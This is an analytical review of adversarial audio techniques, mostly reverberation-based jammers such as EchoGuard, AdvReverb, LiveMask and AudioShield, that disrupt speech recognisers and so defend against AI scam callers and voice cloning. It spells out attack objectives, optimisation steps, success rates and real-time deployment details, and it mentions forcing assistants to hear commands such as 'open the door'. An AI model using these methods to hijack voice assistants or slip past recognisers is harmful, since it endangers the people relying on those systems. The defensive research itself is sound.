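*AdvDDoS*, by Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023), adds the same noise to any utterance. They started with sound features that a recogniser associates with a chosen target and worked backwards to a noise that carries them. They designed the noise on their own recogniser, then tried it on commercial ones. On Tencent's service, the word error rate reached 83.26% and the success rate 53.25%. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which presents a rival protective system called AudioShield, criticises AdvDDoS for greatly reducing audio quality.

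In *KenKu*, a study of attacks on voice assistants, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) adjusted a sound, such as a song, until its features resembled those of a spoken command, while keeping the added disturbance small. They report a 100% success rate on five online recognition services, but success meant that the service transcribed the attacker's chosen command, which is a much more specific goal than making a transcript wrong. The method also optimises the disturbance for one particular recording, which nobody has in advance on a live call.

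In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) suspected that recognisers rely on faint components of speech that people ignore. Their program, Kenansville, splits speech into its component frequencies, deletes those below an intensity threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The name comes from a recogniser that transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. To find the mildest change that causes an error, the program tries up to 15 thresholds for each word and checks the transcript each time.

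The victim of a scam call cannot check the recogniser's transcripts, so it matters whether an alteration made for one recogniser works on another. Abdullah and colleagues estimated this for five recognisers of the time. Words altered to defeat Google's model for phone calls had a 42 to 87% chance of defeating the other four. Words altered to defeat DeepSpeech 1, a weaker open model, had a 3% chance of defeating Google's phone model. Abdullah and colleagues calculated these figures from the average distortion each recogniser tolerated, and did not run every altered word through every recogniser. Even so, a designer should probably develop alterations against the most robust recogniser available, which was Whisper in EchoGuard's tests.

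Kenansville's threshold sets how much sound it removes, and Kenku has a similar setting that trades effectiveness against audible disturbance. A stronger setting would raise their success rates but make the speech harder to follow. So EchoGuard's higher success rates are good evidence of an advantage only if listeners understood the altered voices about equally well.

### Results on six recognisers

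The researchers used recordings from LibriSpeech (audiobooks), TED-LIUM (TED talks) and SPGISpeech (company earnings calls). They tested DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Vosk, Whisper, SpeechBrain and IBM Watson.

| Recogniser | EchoGuard against the earlier jammers |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Vosk, IBM Watson | Highest success rate on all three collections |
| Whisper | Highest success rate, but low in absolute terms: 0.14 on LibriSpeech |
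| SpeechBrain | Slightly below the others |

Grabovski and colleagues play down the SpeechBrain result because few real services use that software and its general accuracy is mediocre. Its limited use is a fair reason if few scammers use it either. But its mediocre accuracy makes the result more awkward, since a weaker recogniser should be easier to confuse. The exception also shows that the ranking of jammers depends on the recogniser, even among only six recognisers.

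Whisper matters far more than DeepSpeech because it is free, widely used and much more accurate. All four jammers did worst against it. The researchers suggest this is because OpenAI trained Whisper on a very large collection that included many noisy recordings. Developers of newer recognisers have also trained on varied audio, so the Whisper result is probably a better guide to current systems than the results on the older models. The Google service that transcribed victims in the ViKing experiment was not among the six recognisers tested.

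Claburn's report quotes the rate of 0.14 but not the word error rate (WER) above which a transcript counted as spoiled. The researchers call such transcripts "significantly corrupted", which suggests a fairly high threshold. The sound samples on *ASR Jammer Human Pleasentness Demo*, apparently the researchers' own page, give an idea of how much the meaning of the figure depends on that threshold. Whisper's transcripts of the ten altered recordings there have WERs from 0 to 121%. Seven exceed 20%, but only two exceed 50%.

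The samples also show that a higher WER doesn't always mean a greater loss of meaning. One of the original sentences is "Despite all the accomplishments, a billion people go to bed hungry in this world." In a transcript with a WER of 42%, the billion people "got a better family". Another transcript, with a WER of 50%, begins with nonsense about a competition but still has the people going to bed hungry. A language model would get a better idea of what the speaker meant from the second transcript.

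Grabovski told The Register in June 2025 that the team expected to improve the results on Whisper and hoped to commercialise ASRJam soon. No follow-up paper or product appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Which effect does the work

Claburn reports results only for the three effects together. Without an ablation (a test that switches effects off one at a time), readers cannot tell whether the reverberation contributes much.

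Simulated rooms added only a few points to Whisper small's WER in Goswami's test, and movement added only a few points to the average WER in *FFASR*. If EchoGuard's settings resemble ordinary rooms and gentle movement, those two effects alone would probably not ruin one transcript in seven. Its reverberation may be harsher than an ordinary room's, or the attenuation may cause many of the failures.

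Abdullah and colleagues showed that a very short disturbance can cause errors in the words that follow it. They removed half of the frequency components from one speech sound, lasting 31 milliseconds on average, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. By comparing the transcripts before and after, they estimated that this could spoil seven of the next ten words for Facebook's Wit service, but only two for Google's standard model. Which speech sound they altered made little difference to the words that followed. The recognisers date from 2019, and removing frequencies is different from turning down the volume, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that brief attenuation contributes strongly.

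A proper ablation would compare all eight combinations of the three effects, including the unaltered voice, on the same sentences. If the samples were independent, a tester would need about 1,030 sentences per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 14% from one of 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same sentences in every version usually reduces that number. People would also have to listen to the versions, because the effect that causes the most recognition errors may also make the speech hardest for them to understand.

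### What the listening tests measured

According to Claburn, the researchers' claim that EchoGuard "strikes the best balance between clarity and pleasantness" is based on a survey with an unspecified number of participants.

Pleasantness matters because a stranger may hang up on a harsh voice. But outscoring three jammers that the researchers themselves call harsh is weak evidence that EchoGuard sounds pleasant. Clarity ratings also do not establish intelligibility, because a listener can find a voice clear and still write down the wrong digit. The survey therefore cannot replace a test with typed answers and a noise control.

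Readers also can't judge the precision of the result without knowing the number of participants. If preferences between two jammers had a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, a survey of 40 listeners would estimate the average difference to within about 0.3 points. That would be precise enough to find a clear favourite, but 40 listeners would be too few to learn much about older people or non-native listeners as separate groups.

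Kenansville's listening test was closer to a real call, and it shows how a study can miss a loss of intelligibility. Abdullah and colleagues telephoned people recruited online, played them a conversation about a minute long, and asked them to write it down. Parts of the conversation were altered, but the listeners were not told. Of the 61 people in the final sample, 98% transcribed the unaltered speech correctly, and 90% did so for the altered speech.

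The researchers had chosen a strict significance level of 1% in advance, so when the difference gave a p-value of 0.024, they concluded that the alteration did not hinder comprehension. That conclusion is too strong. The published averages match 60 correct answers out of 61 for unaltered speech and 55 for altered speech. The test statistic is consistent with five people getting only the unaltered speech right and nobody getting only the altered speech right. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1 to 15 percentage points, so a designer who wants to rule out a loss of more than five points could not accept Kenansville on this evidence. All the participants were between 18 and 55, which leaves out many of the people who lose the most money to phone scams.

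### Whether one spoiled transcript in seven stops a scam

Grabovski and colleagues argue that even the Whisper result could be enough. They describe 0.14 as "1 in 6", though it is closer to one in seven, and suggest that a misheard key term can derail the language model's replies. A scam call has many turns, so the chance of at least one failure adds up. If each turn independently has a 14% chance of a spoiled transcript, the chance of at least one in ten turns is

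1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

An agent can usually recover from a spoiled greeting, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The scam depends on a few turns in which the victim gives a code, a name or a password, and the agent can ask for those again. Fang and colleagues saw their scam agents retry when a victim supplied faulty information. If failures really are independent, the chance that three attempts at a code all produce spoiled transcripts is 0.14³, or 0.3%.

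Failures may instead depend on the speaker, because the same voice with the same distortion could confuse the recogniser every time. In the extreme case, 14% of speakers have every turn spoiled and the others have none. Repeating the code then does not help the agent, but most calls contain no spoiled transcripts.

| Assumption | Calls with a spoiled transcript in ten turns | Calls in which three attempts at a code all fail |
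| --- | --- | --- |
| Every turn independent | 78% | 0.3% |
| Same outcome for all of a speaker's turns | 14% | 14% |

The same assumption makes disruption look almost certain and makes asking again most effective. The true figures probably lie between the two rows, and recordings of many sentences from each speaker would show where.

Real agents are worse at recovering from errors than the independent case implies. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how well voice agents collect exact names and numbers from a simulated caller who spells accurately and corrects mistakes. The agents did not reliably notice when they might have misheard something. When they did check a wrong answer, they repaired only 24 to 37% of the errors. If an agent checks every code once and repairs errors at that rate, a 14% failure rate falls to between 9 and 11%. If it never checks, the failure rate stays at 14%. Either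 rate would be a benefit across thousands of calls but would give the person on any single call little protection.

These estimates assume that a spoiled transcript always loses the code and an unspoiled one always captures it, but there are exceptions to both. *Talk2Agent* (2026), a benchmark of spoken instructions to software agents, notes that a transcript can look almost perfect and still change the one detail a task depends on. EchoGuard may therefore garble some codes even in sentences counted as failures for the jammer. The errors could also fall where they help the jammer. In *τ-Voice* (2026), which tested agents on simulated customer service calls, transcription errors were most common when callers spelled out names and email addresses to prove their identity.

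Repeated questions might also make the victim suspicious or impatient enough to hang up, but a 14% failure rate would cause few of them. If the agent repeats each failed turn until it gets a usable transcript, each turn takes 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16 attempts on average, so the call has about 16% more turns. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar measure, which compares the number of turns in spoken and written conversations, and classes anything below 20% extra as minimal.

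The same work defines a measure better suited to this question, the probability that an agent achieves its goal given that a recognition error occurred. If g is that probability and s is the additional share of calls in which the jammer causes an error, the jammer stops about s(1 − g) of the calls that would otherwise have succeeded. Grabovski and colleagues' success rates help estimate s, but estimating g requires whole calls with a working agent.

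Such a test also needs calls without the jammer. Even with a strict procedure for collecting details, the agents in *τ-Elicitation* succeeded in all three test environments on only 37 to 54% of tasks. Counting every failed call as a success for EchoGuard would credit it with many failures it did not cause. For this reason, *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) recommends subtracting the result for matching clean audio. It also warns against treating a request for clarification as proof of recovery, since an agent may ask again and still get the task wrong.

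Developers now expect agents to guard against mishearing. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, includes guidance that an agent working from a transcript should allow for recognition errors and clarify anything ambiguous before an irreversible step. Agents that process the sound directly should do the same, taking particular care over codes and names. EchoGuard's success rate on Whisper's transcripts does not predict how often it would mislead agents that follow this guidance.

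## Computing an impulse response to mislead a model

A designer can keep the form of reverberation but let software choose the numbers in the impulse response, whereas EchoGuard's room effects were not tailored to any one recogniser. The software starts from a real room's response and adjusts it step by step until a model makes mistakes. In one set of tests, this forced a recogniser to output a chosen false transcript 95% of the time, but the software needed full access to the recogniser and the whole sentence in advance. Similar methods for hiding a speaker's identity need less, and some run on live speech, but they are not designed to hide the words.

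### Adding a signal or filtering the voice

Most attempts to mislead speech models add a calculated signal d to the voice x:

y = x + d

A room-like change convolves the voice with a calculated response h:

y = x ∗ h

The difference is easiest to hear in pauses. An added signal keeps playing when the speaker stops, usually as a hiss or buzz, while a convolved voice falls silent once the reverberation fades. Convolution can strengthen or weaken frequencies already in the voice, but it cannot add new ones.

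In *AdvReverb* (2023), Chen, Lu and colleagues tested three ways of making an added signal less noticeable. Two limited its strength, but 30 listeners could still tell the altered recordings from clean ones fairly reliably. The third hid the signal beneath louder parts of the voice, where people cannot hear it. Listeners found this much harder to detect, but a filter that removes inaudible sound also removed the added signal. When the researchers optimised the signal to survive the filter, it worked in at least 92% of attempts but became easy to hear. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes a similar trade-off for recordings played through a loudspeaker, where a stronger added signal works in more rooms but is easier to notice.

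Reverberation avoids this problem because people hear it all the time and attribute it to the room, so even a plainly audible change can seem ordinary. Attacks on newer models that process audio directly also use this idea, as in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026). Someone protecting their own voice has less need for secrecy than an attacker, but natural-sounding decay should also make the words easier to follow.

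### How AdvReverb works

AdvReverb is an attack. It alters a recording so that a model produces an output the attacker has chosen, such as a command to a voice assistant. It has four steps:

1. Software aligns the recording with its transcript and cuts it into phonemes, the individual speech sounds. It groups very short phonemes together, because each piece must be longer than the impulse response.
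2. It convolves each piece with its own response. All of these begin as copies of one response measured in a real room and cut to 0.2 seconds in most of the tests.
3. It joins the pieces with short overlapping fades, since abrupt joins would click.
4. It runs the result through the model, calculates how each number in each response affects the error, and changes the numbers slightly. For transcription it repeats this 3,000 times.

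The quantity to minimise is

model error + α (‖x ∗ r − x′‖ + average of ‖r − r′ₖ‖)

Here r is the real room's response, r′ₖ is the altered response for piece k, and x′ is the finished recording. The model error is small when the output matches the attacker's choice. The two terms in brackets measure how far the recording and the responses differ from those of the real room. A larger α keeps the sound more natural but leaves the software less freedom to mislead the model.

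The optimised responses differ from the original mostly in the faint later part and hardly at all in the strong early reflections. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the attack's success to the later part. Longer responses gave the software more numbers to adjust, so they raised the success rate but lowered the predicted sound quality.

### Success rates and sound quality

The researchers tested AdvReverb on three tasks. Success here means that the model gave exactly the output chosen in advance.

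| Task | Success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting a keyword | 99% | 30.3 dB | 3.57 |
| Identifying a speaker | 97% | 29.1 dB | 3.82 |
| Transcribing speech (wav2vec 2.0) | 95% | 18.7 dB | 3.11 |

The quality figures are easy to misread because they compare the altered speech with the same speech in the real room. Compared with the dry recording, the signal-to-noise ratio was below −4 decibels and PESQ was below 1.90. Ordinary reverberation scored about as badly, so the optimisation did little further damage. But a caller speaking close to the phone starts with nearly dry speech, so the listener would hear the whole change.

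Like STOI, the signal-to-noise ratio penalises harmless delays. A copy of a voice delayed enough to be uncorrelated with the original sounds identical but scores −3 decibels, so a score below −4 decibels is a poor guide to how the speech sounds.

Chen and colleagues also asked their 30 listeners to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each clip was to have been altered. The ratings gave an equal error rate of 0.33. This measure labels every clip rated above a cut-off as altered, with the cut-off chosen to mislabel the same share of genuine clips as of altered ones. Here that share was about a third. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 0, so listeners did somewhat better than chance.

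If ratings of both kinds of clip follow bell curves of equal width, an equal error rate of 0.33 means the average ratings are 0.88 standard deviations apart. The rate for added signals of limited strength was about 0.07, which means a gap of nearly 3 standard deviations. This comparison favors AdvReverb, though, because listeners had to tell it from natural reverberation, whereas they compared the added signals with clean speech. The test also did not measure intelligibility. The listeners, graduate students and academic staff aged 18 to 48, judged whether a clip was suspicious and did not write down what they heard.

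### Why AdvReverb cannot protect a call

The first obstacle is that AdvReverb needs the model's internal calculations to work out how to change the response, and the victim of a scam call doesn't have access to them. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the model's outputs. It succeeded in 73 to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, but used 2,300 to 63,103 queries per clip and sounded worse.

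Timing is an equally serious problem because the software needs the complete recording and its transcript before it starts. The query-based version also took roughly 30 to 400 seconds per clip on a server.

The attack also has to make the recogniser write one particular sentence. This is much harder than making it write any wrong one, which is all a jammer needs, so a jammer could probably use milder changes or work with less knowledge. The 95% success rate does not show how much milder the changes could be, or whether they would work on a different recogniser.

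In the poster *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Parveez describes a small replication at Purdue University Fort Wayne with 113 audiobook clips. AdvReverb succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on wav2vec 2.0 and in all attempts on the English version of Whisper base, a small model. The first figure matches 1,087 successes in 1,130 attempts, or ten per clip. Predicted quality was lower than in the original study, with PESQ scores of 1.86 and 2.13 and signal-to-noise ratios of 15.5 and 18.7 decibels. The poster does not state whether the comparison was with dry or reverberant speech, so a difference in measurement may explain part of the drop.

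EchoGuard and the earlier jammers did worst against Whisper, but its base model did not resist an attack optimised directly against it.

Parveez also tested four ways of detecting altered recordings. One measures high-frequency energy in pauses. It detected added signals well but was no better than chance on AdvReverb, as expected if convolution leaves pauses clean. A detector based on low-frequency energy showed the opposite pattern. The other two, which add noise and check whether the output changes, worked on everything. In the original study, a similar check that added noise and further reverberation detected AdvReverb well, but much less well once the attack had been optimised to survive it. Software can therefore still detect reverberation that people accept as natural, and an optimised response may stop working when the sound passes through another room.

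### Hiding who is speaking

The same technique can protect people from software that identifies them by voice. In *Privacy-Utility Balanced Voice De-Identification Using Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) aimed to hide the speaker's identity from machines while keeping the voice recognisable to people and the words recognisable to both.

A speaker identification model converts a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. The researchers' software starts with a real room response and adjusts it so that the recording's embedding moves away from the user's and towards another person's. As in AdvReverb, a penalty keeps the response close to the original, but the software uses one response for the whole recording and does not need a transcript.

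They tested the filter with 40 speakers and 2,189 recordings. Four speaker identification models failed to identify the speaker in 98.5 to 100% of cases. On the same recordings, a speech recogniser's word accuracy fell only from 97.2% to between 93.1 and 96.7%. Word accuracy as they define it equals one minus the WER, so the WER rose from 2.8% to at most 6.9%. An ordinary room causes about as many extra transcription errors.

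Fifty volunteers then judged whether recordings were original. They accepted 45% of the altered recordings and rejected 13% of the originals. The most common reason for rejecting altered recordings was "obvious reverberation". Many people evidently noticed the effect, but few reported an unnatural voice or unclear words.

Filters made for one identification model succeeded against others 16 to 90% of the time. When the researchers optimised a filter against three models together and tested it on a fourth, it succeeded 69 to 96% of the time. Filters optimised against all four defeated commercial services from iFLYTEK and Microsoft in 83% and 77% of cases respectively. Optimising against several models helps, and a jammer's designer could do the same with speech recognisers.

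Computing these filters took 0.63 seconds for each second of speech on a desktop computer, and 1.34 and 1.65 seconds on two laptops. Even on the desktop, the computation could not start until the recording had finished, because the optimisation works on the complete utterance.

*VoiceBlock* (O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues, 2022) removed this wait by training a neural network in advance to choose the filter. The network processes the voice as it arrives and sets a new filter every 8 milliseconds, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The filters are much shorter than a room's impulse response, so they vary the voice's tone colour rather than adding reverberation. The user needs to supply less than a minute of speech beforehand.

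VoiceBlock reduced correct identifications from 99% to 3% on the model it was trained against, but only from 96% to 35% on a model not used in training. Listeners rated its sound quality close to that of the original recordings, but this result depends on only seven of the 20 listeners. The researchers excluded the other 13, mostly for rating loud white noise above clean speech. An earlier filter by O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) was also less conspicuous than an existing attack of equal strength.

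### ClearMask and voice cloning

*ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses optimised reverberation against voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a person from a short recording. It alters the recording so that the clone sounds like someone else. It first removes 12 narrow frequency bands chosen for their effect on the spectrogram, then changes the texture of the sound with an audio style-transfer tool. Finally, it adds reverberation using a real room response of at most 30 milliseconds, optimised against three cloning models.

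A live version called LiveMask skips the second stage, which needs the whole recording. For each user, it optimises one 30-millisecond response on 150 seconds of that person's speech and then applies it to anything they say. It also removes 16 fixed frequency bands. The table shows how often a speaker verification model rejected clones made from the altered speech. The optimisation used none of the three cloning models.

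| Protection | YourTTS | DiffVC | AGAIN-VC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| ClearMask, reverberation only | 83.5% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| ClearMask, all three stages | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| LiveMask, reverberation only | 83.5% | 89.4% | 93.6% |
| LiveMask, both stages | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

LiveMask's single response worked about as well as responses optimised for each recording, which is encouraging for anyone designing a universal distortion. Both kinds of response also worked against the commercial services ElevenLabs and Play.ht, and the verification model rejected at least 97% of their clones.

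Wang and colleagues give LiveMask's delay as about 30 milliseconds, the length of the response. Ordinary convolution would add only buffering delay if the strongest part of the response came first. LiveMask's rejection rate stayed above 97% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 16,000 samples per second. At the telephone rate of 8,000, the cloning software worked less well.

The evidence on sound quality is weaker. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave LiveMask 3.0 out of 5 and ClearMask 3.1. Their STOI scores were 0.59 and 0.65, which would be poor for noisy speech but are hard to interpret for room effects. The researchers asked 28 people to compare the cloned voices with the real ones, and fewer than 2% of the clones made from protected speech sounded similar. They neither asked people to write down the protected speech nor ran it through a recogniser.

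### Attempts to remove the protection

Someone who knows the impulse response can try to undo it by deconvolution. Convolution multiplies the voice's spectrum by the response's spectrum, H(f), so dividing by H(f) recovers the original voice, except at frequencies the filter has removed completely, where H(f) is zero.

Wang and colleagues tested ClearMask against two kinds of attacker. The first knew nothing about it and tried standard processing, such as reducing the sampling rate or storing each sample with less precision. The second knew the method but not the response or its length, so it used the same practice models to estimate responses of various lengths and tried to deconvolve the speech with each. Neither could produce a clone that passed verification.

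This result should not be credited to the reverberation. The researchers say that the other two stages, frequency removal and style transfer, played critical roles and are irreversible. The attacker also had no sample of the real voice to use as a target. A test of reverberation alone could have ended differently. The published test covers ClearMask but not LiveMask.

An attacker could also train a neural network on matching pairs of original and protected speech. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) examines this scenario for speaker identification. Anyone with the protection software can make as many pairs as they like. LiveMask optimises a separate response for each user, which would at least prevent an attacker from learning one response and removing it from everybody's speech.

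### From hiding a voice to hiding words

A speaker's identity stays the same throughout a recording, so a constant filter can keep shifting the speaker embedding in the same direction. Words depend on changes from one moment to the next, and a recogniser can learn to ignore the filter's largely fixed change to the sound's spectrum. ClearMask's impulse response is only slightly longer than one of Whisper's 25-millisecond frames, so it has none of the late reverberation that most hinders recognisers.

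The small loss of word accuracy in the 2022 identity study fits this explanation but is limited evidence for it, because the response was optimised only against speaker identification. One optimised against word recognition might have done more damage. Chen and colleagues gave AdvReverb a separate response for each speech sound because they thought a single response could not control local details precisely enough. That reasoning applies more strongly to forcing a particular transcript than to jamming, which only needs to cause errors anywhere in the transcript.

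A designer could adapt LiveMask's approach by replacing the embeddings with transcription errors. With practice recognisers j, sentences xᵢ and correct transcripts tᵢ, the software would look for the response h that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ errorⱼ(xᵢ ∗ h, tᵢ) − λ ‖h − r‖

As before, r is a real room response, and λ controls how close h must stay to it. The calculation happens once, before any call, so the result would be universal. It would also be zero-query if the scammer's recogniser was not among the practice models. None of the studies above tested this, and the success rates for cloning don't show how well it would work against transcription. *Whispering Under the Eaves* notes that slow offline optimisation has typically kept existing methods for protecting words out of live conversations.

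Some evidence suggests that optimisation would find more effective impulse responses than trial and error does. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues optimised filters that stayed constant throughout a clip and had only 64 or 128 adjustable numbers. On recordings of single spoken words, these filters reduced two models' accuracy significantly more than randomly chosen filters within the same limits. But the researchers had access to the models, optimised a new filter for each clip, and did not test whether people could still understand the words. Training the models on audio altered by such filters restored part of the lost accuracy.

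The penalty for unnatural responses may also make the jammer less effective, because a response unlike any room's could confuse recognisers more, though it would probably confuse people more too. A designer would have to try several values of λ and measure, for each one, the recogniser's errors and how many words people understand.

### Fixed and optimised reverberation compared

For a live call, the realistic choice is between a fixed room effect and a response optimised in advance. A fixed effect is simpler and has some results on transcription, though they are weak for Whisper. A response optimised in advance would run just as fast and might cause more errors, but the evidence for it comes from work on protecting voices, not transcription. Optimising a response for each utterance is practical only for recordings the user can process before sharing.

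| | Fixed room effect | Optimised in advance | Optimised for each utterance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge needed | None about the target | Practice models and sample speech; LiveMask uses 150 seconds from the user | For AdvReverb, the target model or thousands of queries, plus the transcript; for ClearMask, practice models only |
| Delay | Little beyond buffering | About 30 ms for LiveMask, 56 ms for VoiceBlock | The whole utterance plus computing time, about a minute on average for ClearMask |
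| Effect on unseen models | EchoGuard spoiled 14% of Whisper's transcripts of audiobook speech | LiveMask led to rejection of at least 97% of commercial clones; VoiceBlock left 35% of speakers identifiable; neither targets words | The 2022 identity filters defeated two commercial services in 77% and 83% of cases; AdvReverb's tests do not cover unseen recognisers without queries |
| Naturalness | Can copy a real room exactly | Predicted quality of 3.0 out of 5 for LiveMask; seven listeners rated VoiceBlock close to clean speech | Listeners had an equal error rate of 0.33 when telling AdvReverb from natural reverberation |

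## Making it work in a live call or a room

Software can add reverberation or echo to a live voice with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, because the effect uses only sound the speaker has already made. Making sure that only the altered voice gets recorded is harder. Call software may remove the effect before the voice leaves the computer, and in a shared room the unaltered voice still reaches a recording device through the air. Other live jammers have spoiled far more transcripts than EchoGuard, but the strongest of them delays the voice by at least 0.4 seconds.

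### Delay and computation

Audio software processes sound in blocks. At 16,000 samples a second, a 10-millisecond block holds 160 samples. The software waits for a block to fill, then processes it and sends it on while the next one fills. The added delay is one block plus the computing time, which must be shorter than a block or the software would fall behind. A longer reverberation tail adds no delay unless it is time-reversed, as in Arai's experiments.

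Calculated directly, an impulse response of 0.8 seconds takes 12,800 multiplications and additions per output sample, or about 205 million a second. A modern phone can manage that, but it would waste battery. Partitioned fast convolution does the same job with much less work:

1. The software cuts the impulse response into 80 pieces of 160 samples and converts each piece to the frequency domain once, before the call.
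2. It converts each new block of speech to the frequency domain and stores the result with those of the previous 79 blocks.
3. It multiplies the newest block by the first piece of the response, the block before it by the second piece, and so on, and adds up the products.
4. It converts the sum back into sound.

Step 3 takes 80 × 161 = 12,880 complex multiplications per block. Each needs four ordinary multiplications, which makes about 5 million a second. The conversions bring the total to roughly 6 million. A single echo needs only one multiplication and one addition per sample.

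Recommendation G.114, the International Telecommunication Union's planning guide for telephone networks, treats mouth-to-ear delays below about 150 milliseconds as having little effect on most conversations and advises planners not to exceed 400. Adding 10 milliseconds to a call that already has a delay of 120 would keep it below 150. VoiceBlock, the live filter for hiding a speaker's identity, adds 56 milliseconds, which would bring the total to 176.

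### From the microphone to the other end of the line

On a computer, a jammer can act as a virtual microphone, which other programs select like a real one. Phone operating systems generally do not let ordinary apps alter the outgoing sound of a cellular call, so a jammer on a phone needs the phone maker's cooperation, an internet calling app, or an external microphone.

Call software processes the sound it receives from a virtual microphone, and this processing may include noise suppression and dereverberation (removing reflections from the voice). Microsoft, for example, announced in 2022 that Teams would reduce room reverberation. Such software can't distinguish a jammer's reverberation from a room's, so it may remove part of the effect before the voice leaves the computer. Users can turn some of this processing off, and a calling app with a built-in jammer could apply the effect after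 the processing.

*Whispering Under the Eaves*, which presents AudioShield, reports the only test here with real call software. The researchers sent altered speech through Zoom, recorded it on the receiving computer, and gave the recording to speech recognisers. In 80% of cases, the recognisers got at least half of the characters wrong. AudioShield resynthesises the whole voice and does not add a reverberant tail, so the result does not show that reverberation would survive Zoom as well. The method is still worth copying, because a recording made at the sending end would not show what the call software removes.

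Next, a codec compresses the voice for transmission. Traditional telephone lines also carry only a narrow band, nominally from 300 to 3,400 hertz. This band acts approximately as a fixed filter b, and the order of two fixed filters makes no difference:

(x ∗ h) ∗ b = (x ∗ b) ∗ h

Reverberation within the band therefore passes through intact, but an effect that relies on higher frequencies does not. AudioShield kept working when the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 10,000 samples a second. That rate still preserves sound up to 5,000 hertz, so the test does not show how well AudioShield would work on a telephone line.

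The effect of compression is less predictable. The older G.711 codec stores each sample with a small rounding error that shrinks when the sound is quiet, so it should preserve a fading tail fairly well. Many mobile codecs model sound as one voice passing through one vocal tract, and overlapping reflections fit that model poorly. Some systems stop transmitting when they detect a pause and play artificial background noise instead, which can cut off the tail. Tay and colleagues measured the effects of coding and reverberation separately, so their results do not show how the two combine.

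The effect may also interfere with fraud detection software. Speech recorded in one room and played back in another carries the impulse responses of both rooms. *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection* (Gaubitch and Looney) investigates using this to tell a live talker from a recording. Speech from a caller who runs a jammer in an ordinary room would also carry two impulse responses, one real and one artificial, so a bank with such a detector could mistake a genuine customer for a recording.

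### Hearing one's own voice late

Speakers must not hear their own altered voice. Bernard Lee's experiments around 1950 showed that hearing one's own voice about 0.2 seconds late makes many people slow down, stumble or repeat syllables. Phones and headsets often play a little of the user's voice into the earpiece so that the line does not seem dead. The device should take this signal from before the jammer, because otherwise the user hears every echo.

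When the user is on speakerphone, a jammer can also make the other person hear their own words come back. The other person's voice leaks into the user's microphone, and the echo canceller has to remove it. If the jammer comes between the microphone and the canceller, it adds reverberation to the leaked voice. The canceller then has to model a path that is 0.8 seconds longer than usual and keeps changing if the jammer varies its response, so it may fail. Headphones prevent the leak, and a built-in jammer can avoid the problem by working after the canceller.

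### AudioShield

AudioShield changes speech in a less direct way than reverberation does. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder E turns the voice x into a compact set of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder D turns such a code back into sound. AudioShield adds a fixed set of numbers δ in between:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

The decoder has learned to produce speech, so the change comes out as an altered voice and not as added hiss.

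The researchers calculated δ in advance on an older open recogniser, DeepSpeech 2. They adjusted it until the recogniser tended to output a particular command, such as "open the door", whatever the speaker had said. They also pulled δ towards the latent code of a synthetic voice speaking that command. This second goal raised the success rate from 55% to about 80% on the Chinese services iFlytek and Alibaba, which they had not used in the design. The finished δ is universal and zero-query, like EchoGuard's effects.

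They tested it on 2,000 recordings lasting one to five seconds. Success again means a character error rate of at least 50%.

| Recogniser | Success rate | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 99.5% |
| MooER | 80.0% | 98.3% |

The last two recognisers are built on large language models. EchoGuard's 14% on Whisper came from different recordings and possibly a different threshold, but those factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

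The table somewhat overstates AudioShield's performance because it covers only the command "open the door". Across ten commands, the success rate on iFlytek averaged 70.6% and ranged from 55.9% to 81.9%. In live use, the software picks at random from several prepared versions of δ, so the average is a better guide.

It is much less certain whether people understand speech altered by AudioShield, because listeners rated its quality but did not have to write down the words. The 49 listeners, aged 18 to 30, gave it an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, while the three rival methods scored between 1.16 and 1.56. NISQA, a program that predicts such ratings, gave AudioShield 2.45 and clean speech 3.99.

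One of the researchers' tests shows why a quality score is not enough. When they passed altered speech through the autoencoder again to try to remove the protection, they found that people could no longer understand the result, which had a NISQA score of 2.03. But AudioShield's output scored about the same, with 2.02 for the command "play music" and 2.09 for "open the website". Either those versions are also hard to understand, or the score does not reflect intelligibility.

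For the live test, a loudspeaker played ten clips half a metre from a gaming laptop, which altered the sound and passed it to a virtual microphone. AudioShield succeeded on eight clips against Google and nine against each of the other three commercial services, or 87.5% overall. With only ten clips, nine successes are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. In a further test with three people, success varied widely by speaker and place. Their average success rates were 84%, 75% and 68%, and individual combinations of speaker, place, device and recogniser ranged from two clips in ten to all ten. Someone relying on AudioShield would need to know how well it works on their own voice.

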